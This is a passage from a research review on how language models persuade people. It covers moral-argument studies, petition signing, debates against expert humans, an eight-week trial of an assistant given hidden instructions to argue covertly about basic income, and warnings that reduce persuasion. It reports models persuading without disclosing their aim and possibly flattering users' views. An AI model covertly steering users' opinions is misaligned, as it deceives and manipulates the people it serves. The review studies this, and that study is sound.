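In the experiment on assault weapons, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it, so deference to a machine can't explain the shift. The models came across as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who seemed more original and more inclined to tell stories. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded partly because they seemed logical and well informed, but they didn't vary these impressions at random. The models were also no more persuasive overall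 than the human writers, despite seeming better informed.

The models' messages moved people more if they already supported the policy, by about one extra point for every 20 points of initial support. This fits poorly with novelty as the main cause, because supporters had probably heard more of the arguments in favour. The theory can account for it only if supporters also found those arguments more valid. The shifts are small enough for a demand effect to have contributed, although Bai and colleagues think demand alone is unlikely to have produced them.

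### The beliefs an attitude depends on

People may accept a new argument without changing their attitude if the attitude doesn't depend on the belief it challenges. For example, two people might defend eating meat, one because she believes people need it to stay healthy and the other because he believes farm animals hardly suffer. Evidence about healthy vegetarians could convince both that meat is unnecessary, but only the first would have much reason to reconsider.

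In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), Velez, Liu and Clifford used a language model to identify a political view each participant held deeply and the belief they described as central to it. Participants then received a factual argument against that central belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they addressed, and those beliefs were still weaker a week later. Arguments against the central belief had larger and more lasting effects on attitudes.

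This is good evidence that the choice of argument matters, because both groups read a case against their own position. The arguments against central beliefs also responded to something participants had said, which may have made them feel better understood. But the experiments on listening give little reason to think that feeling understood would change their views on an issue.

The result seems to conflict with the British study, where personalisation added only about 0.4 points, even though one version gave the model each person's own explanation of their view. A likely reason is that a chatbot without this information can learn it during the conversation, while a written argument aimed at the wrong belief can't be adjusted.

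### What counts as new on a moral question?

These political studies mostly measured the effect of facts, but a moral verdict usually combines a fact with a principle. Someone might think it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons, believe that lobsters feel no pain, and see nothing wrong with boiling them alive. A model could give this person a new fact by describing evidence that lobsters do feel pain. If the person already believed that lobsters feel pain but had never connected this with cooking lobsters, the model could point out a new implication of a principle they held. Or it could argue for a new principle, such as that killing an animal wrongs it even if the death is painless.

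New facts can change a person's verdict on a case without changing their moral principles, whereas a new principle would change their verdicts on many other cases too. The table sorts the moral studies into three categories by what the models seem mainly to have supplied. The sorting is approximate, since a free conversation can fit all three.

| Study | What the model mainly supplied | Were the facts fixed? |
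|---|---|---|
| Allen and Caviola, chimpanzees and digital humans | Facts about suffering | Only for digital humans, and many people rejected them |
| Karakaş and Jaeger, eating meat | Facts about what is necessary or natural | No |
| Crabtree and colleagues, transgender rights | Implications of values such as fairness | No |
| Sheen, kidney markets | Facts, principles or stories, depending on the group | No |
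| Landes and colleagues, everyday dilemmas | Facts and implications, or just a verdict | Partly |
| Teng and colleagues, everyday wrongdoing | A mixture | Partly |
| Tamura and colleagues, trolley dilemmas | Implications and principles | Yes, by the scenario |
| Krügel and colleagues, footbridge dilemma | A verdict, with or without an argument | Yes, by the scenario |
| Lyu and colleagues, 20 dilemmas | Deontological or utilitarian principles | Yes, by the scenario |

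There is little evidence that implications persuade people. Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot had a small immediate effect on agreement with transgender rights. In the British study, instructing models to connect an issue with people's values persuaded less than giving them no strategy. However, many of the issues in that study had little to do with morality, and the models may have inferred people's values inaccurately.

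### Changing a principle while the facts stay the same

None of these experiments clearly shows people adopting a new moral principle while their factual beliefs stay the same. Lyu and colleagues come closest, because their models' arguments were based on a moral theory. But a change of principle should carry over to new cases, and the shifts they found may not have.

The trolley studies show that people's verdicts can change even when the scenario states all the facts. But people may still doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, and an argument for pushing him might work by convincing them that it would. Someone who changes sides may also have given more weight to a principle they already held, without learning a new one.

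The novelty of arguments is a poor explanation for persuasion in these dilemmas. If Krügel and colleagues' verdicts without arguments worked by reminding people of familiar reasons, persuasive arguments theory doesn't readily explain their effect, because it emphasizes unfamiliar arguments.

Researchers could distinguish changes in factual belief from changes in principle by measuring both the belief and the moral judgment that depends on it. Suppose a person rates a fish's capacity to suffer at 30 out of 100 and the badness of harming it at 15, which gives suffering a weight of 0.5. If a conversation raises the ratings to 50 and 25, the weight is the same, so the person has changed a factual belief but not a principle. If the suffering rating stays at 30 and the harm rating rises to 24, the weight rises to 0.8, which looks like a change of principle.

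In Allen and Caviola's study, the rise in digital humans' rated capacity to suffer seems to explain only part of the rise in their harm ratings. The rest could reflect a change of principle, but it could equally come from other factual beliefs or from a wish to please the researchers.

A stronger test would check whether the principle carries over to new cases. A model could argue that equal suffering matters equally in any species, using only pigs as its example. Later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, participants would rate how much fish and lobsters can suffer and how bad it is to harm them. If they gave suffering in these animals more weight than a placebo group did, without rating the animals' capacity to suffer any higher, remembering the model's verdict on pigs would not be enough to explain the difference.

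## Behaviour and everyday use

Almost all the shifts described so far are changes in survey answers. More recently, researchers have measured what people do after a persuasive chat and tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. Nearly all of this work is about politics, although some of the causes are plainly moral.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of several real petitions, including calls for an end to the suffering of mother pigs, action to stop nuclear war, and the right of asylum seekers to work. A model then talked with the person for about seven minutes, with instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control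 group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

Everyone then had the chance to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

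Persuasion had a smaller effect on what people did with their own money. In the first experiment, participants could give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the persuaded group gave about 8p more than the control group. Participants could also decide, at no cost to themselves, whether money raised for the petition's sponsor should go to a different charity instead. The persuaded group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor.

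### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The conversations that changed people's views most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. For each condition, the researchers calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. They also asked participants how much they had learned. The table gives the correlations across conditions, with approximate 95% confidence intervals based on the number of conditions.

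| Correlation between | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Reported learning and effect on attitudes | 0.87 (0.64 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The top row is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. A correlation based on eight conditions is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. The strategies in the second experiment also produced similar numbers of signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 points more than the control conversation, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. The contrast between the lower two rows is better supported, at least in the first experiment, where the intervals don't overlap.

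These correlations compare conditions rather than individual people, so somebody who changed their mind about pig farming may well have signed for that reason, even if the strategy that changed the most minds didn't collect the most signatures.

The mismatch probably arose because attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who has long disliked the confinement of pigs doesn't need more facts about it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Consistent with this, the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Models got more signatures when they helped people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) or led them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6), and the most when they could combine all the strategies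 (23.7).

### Would people sign to please a researcher?

A signature requires more than a rating does, because the person gives their name to a cause and agrees to receive its emails. A participant who only wanted to be helpful might change a rating but decline to sign. The wish to be helpful is therefore a less convincing explanation for signatures than for changed ratings, but it can't be ruled out.

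Experimenter demand could explain an effect of this size. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so a rise of 19.7 points is at least 0.39 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues' strong messages had a larger average effect, about 0.6 standard deviations. A chatbot that asks someone to commit to signing makes much the same kind of request, and the petition appears a few minutes later in the same survey. The researchers didn't store the names and email addresses, so they couldn't check afterwards whether these were genuine.

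The attitude results are some evidence against demand effects. Raising a rating was the easiest way for participants to help the researchers, but in the second experiment support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Many of the extra signatures came from people who had already rated their support at 6 or 7 out of 7, so they had little room to raise it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this ceiling doesn't explain why attitudes and signing responded so differently.

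It is also unclear how much to subtract for compliance. Some people sign a petition in the street because the person with the clipboard was pleasant and they didn't like to refuse. A campaign wouldn't mind, because their signatures count like any others, but the reason matters to a researcher who wants to know whether people came to care more about pigs. The charity could test this by sending everyone a second petition a month later, with no mention of the study, and counting who signs.

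### Contests with expert persuaders

If a model persuades people mainly because the survey makes its aim obvious, a human arguing for the same side in the same survey should do about as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a model or a human, without being told which, and then rated the policy again. The human persuaders were paid, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people compared with a neutral chat.

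| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Models held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| Models without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts after the coaching, but any gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

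The coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write each message, which averaged about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and gave people more time to think of objections. Because speed, length and the amount of information all changed at once, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

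The models and the human debaters argued for the same side, and participants didn't know which they were talking to. Neither deference to a machine nor demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want, can therefore easily explain why the models were more persuasive. Demand effects could still explain part of the effect that both had compared with the neutral chat. A model's 37 claims may also have made its side more obvious than a debater's few sentences did.

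In a further experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 tried the same, using facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the model raised it by 21.3p. The model's advantage of 14.7p (interval 11.3 to 18.1) came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger gifts. Participants who were persuaded gave up real money, but only a few pence, and people may find it easier to give away a bonus than money they already think of as their own.

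The researchers contacted people again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, those who had talked with the model did not give detectably more. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted. That argument applies to at most the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9.

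### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Simon points out that a model's persuasive ability may be harder to turn into influence outside the laboratory. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment to compare persuasion in everyday use with a single openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, which has served as a point of comparison throughout.

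Researchers built an assistant with most of the features of a commercial chatbot and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks and paid each person $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations on subjects of their choice.

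In one group of 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of basic income. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. One of those two groups also had the openly persuasive chat at the end, as part of a survey.

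The researchers chose basic income as a topic on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have settled views on it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. The researchers had also tested the two models behind the assistant in a separate survey experiment, where a single conversation moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

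Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.069), while a single overt chat moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the chat about 21%. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

### Why the overt chat did so much more

The two treatments differed in several ways at once.

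| | Covert assistant | Overt survey chat |
|---|---|---|
| People who encountered the subject | 60% | Everyone |
| Words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Time from argument to final question | Hours to weeks | Minutes |
| Rated more likely to be trying to persuade, compared with control | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Effect on views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had never seen it come up, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, four in ten people never encountered the topic.

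Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive an argument. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions changed views only through those conversations, the effect on the people concerned is

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Correcting for people who never heard the argument therefore closes only about a tenth of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. But the calculation counts a single conversation as exposure, so it doesn't show what would have happened if people had heard the argument every day.

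A passing remark gives people less reason to change their minds than a conversation devoted to the subject, in which the model can answer objections. Length alone probably doesn't explain the smaller effect. People who heard the assigned side at all heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, at 54 words each. That is roughly 150 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat, yet their views moved only about a fifth as far. Remarks scattered over eight weeks, in answers to questions about something else, may be easy to skim and forget.

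The researchers also examined whether hearing more arguments had more effect. From each person's earlier conversations, they predicted how often the assistant would find an opening to make an argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard 1.87 arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that additional arguments have no effect. If every argument had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and the study was too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

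Delay may also matter. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or about 0.14 for those who received an argument. These people weren't randomly selected and may have differed from the others in their interest in economics, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a brief mention fades quickly.

People in the overt group of the survey chat could easily see its purpose, while people in the covert group barely noticed it. Some of the 0.36 effect may therefore come from participants going along with what they took to be the purpose. De Quidt and colleagues' results suggest that this share could be small or very large.

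However, the 1.55 figure shows only that participants recognised the attempt to persuade them, not that they wanted to go along with it. If recognising it made them more resistant, the overt chat might have shifted their views even further had they not noticed.

An earlier test on the same platform falls between the two treatments, because participants had a reason to discuss the subject but the assistant didn't announce its position. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the overt chat on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine. The difference between the social media and basic income results can't simply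 be attributed to experimenter demand, because the topics differed and the comparison group in the social media test had discussed the same subject with a balanced assistant.

The main experiment can't show how much of the gap came from exposure, brevity or demand, because no two groups differed in only one of them. Separating them would require intermediate groups. One group could receive the brief mention inside the survey chat, so that everyone in that group saw it just before answering. Another could receive the full argument but answer the questions in a survey that seemed unrelated. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

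Velez and colleagues used only instructions, not training, to make an assistant try to persuade people, and told it not to try unless a natural opening arose. People exposed to this version were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (about 0.11 standard deviations on each question). A less restrained assistant might be more persuasive, but a company that deployed one would risk driving users away.

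### Models that nobody told to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to take a side, but talking with one can still change what people think. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models or, in the control group, talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again.

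Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people talked with a model, but not in the control group. Participants had no assigned position to guess, so they are unlikely to have produced this pattern by saying what they thought the researchers wanted. The pattern is consistent with people responding to considerations they hadn't weighed before, whether those came from a model or from other citizens and experts.

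The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but conversations with the models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do. They report that individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points out of 10, depending on the set of proposals. These averages ignore direction, so they include people who simply answered differently the second time, and they aren't comparable with the persuasive effects in other studies.

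Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no detectable persuasive effect when models conversed naturally about policy, although voters could move 3.5 percentage points towards a model's ideological position. Their findings and those of Hewitt and colleagues can both be right. Hewitt and colleagues compared shifts on individual proposals, which could go left on one proposal and right on another. Such shifts could cancel out in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, who looked for movement towards a model's politics.

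### Warnings and perceived bias

People might resist persuasion better if they knew that a chatbot could have hidden instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) and hardly changed general trust in AI.

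The warning may have reduced real persuasion by an even larger share. The models mostly argued against people's first answers, so some of the movement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning of partisan bias cut the share of people who completely reversed a misconception from 34% to 22%. They also told one group, without naming a side, that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to keep them balanced, and this made almost no difference. Orchinik and Rand named no side in their warning either, but they did say that a model might have motives. People seem to discount a speaker who may be trying to influence them more than one who may just be mistaken.

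In the strongest condition, people who read the partisan warnings wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. This fits the idea that suspicion makes people look for objections, though the researchers did not separately vary how much people argued.

Demand effects could work in the opposite direction here. A warning about manipulation just before a conversation and a repeated question suggests that the researchers hope to see resistance, so some people may have kept their original answer. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told one group which answer the model would argue for. If participants had mainly wanted to give the model's answer once they knew it, this information should have weakened the warning's effect. It made no detectable difference, but each estimate was imprecise, and most people would have worked out the model's side anyway.

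### Moral questions in everyday conversations

The petition results are the closest to moral persuasion, since the causes included farm animals, refugees and nuclear war, and the effects were broadly similar across them. They suggest that a chatbot could get people to act on moral views they already hold without changing those views, but they don't show that it could get someone who sees nothing wrong with pig farming to sign a petition against it.

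Orchinik and Rand's second experiment included the death penalty, same-sex marriage and transgender people's use of public bathrooms. The effect of a warning did not vary detectably between topics, but with 15 topics and three groups, there were only about 27 people in each combination. The effect could have been much smaller on the moral issues without the researchers noticing. Warnings may also be less relevant to trolley dilemmas or kidney markets, where people have less reason to suspect that a company wants a particular answer.

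For many moral controversies, the main limit on persuasion by language models may be that people rarely bring them up. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion arose in 0.04% of conversations. Participants had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks, so at most about one in 40 would have raised it, and an assistant that waited for a natural opening to argue about it would almost never have found one. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations, compared with 4.5% for everyday matters of money and work.

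Other moral questions arise without anyone naming them. When someone asks for a recipe, a chatbot could suggest lentils instead of chicken and add a line about how chickens live. People also ask for moral advice directly, such as what they owe a relative or whether to keep a promise, and these questions are similar to the dilemmas in Landes and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has asked for a verdict may be more open to it than someone who receives an unrequested remark about basic income. Velez and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about covert campaigns on distant public issues than about a chatbot's influence on how people treat those around them. Researchers could use the same design to study meat eating, by having an assistant mention animal welfare when people ask about food and then checking their grocery receipts.
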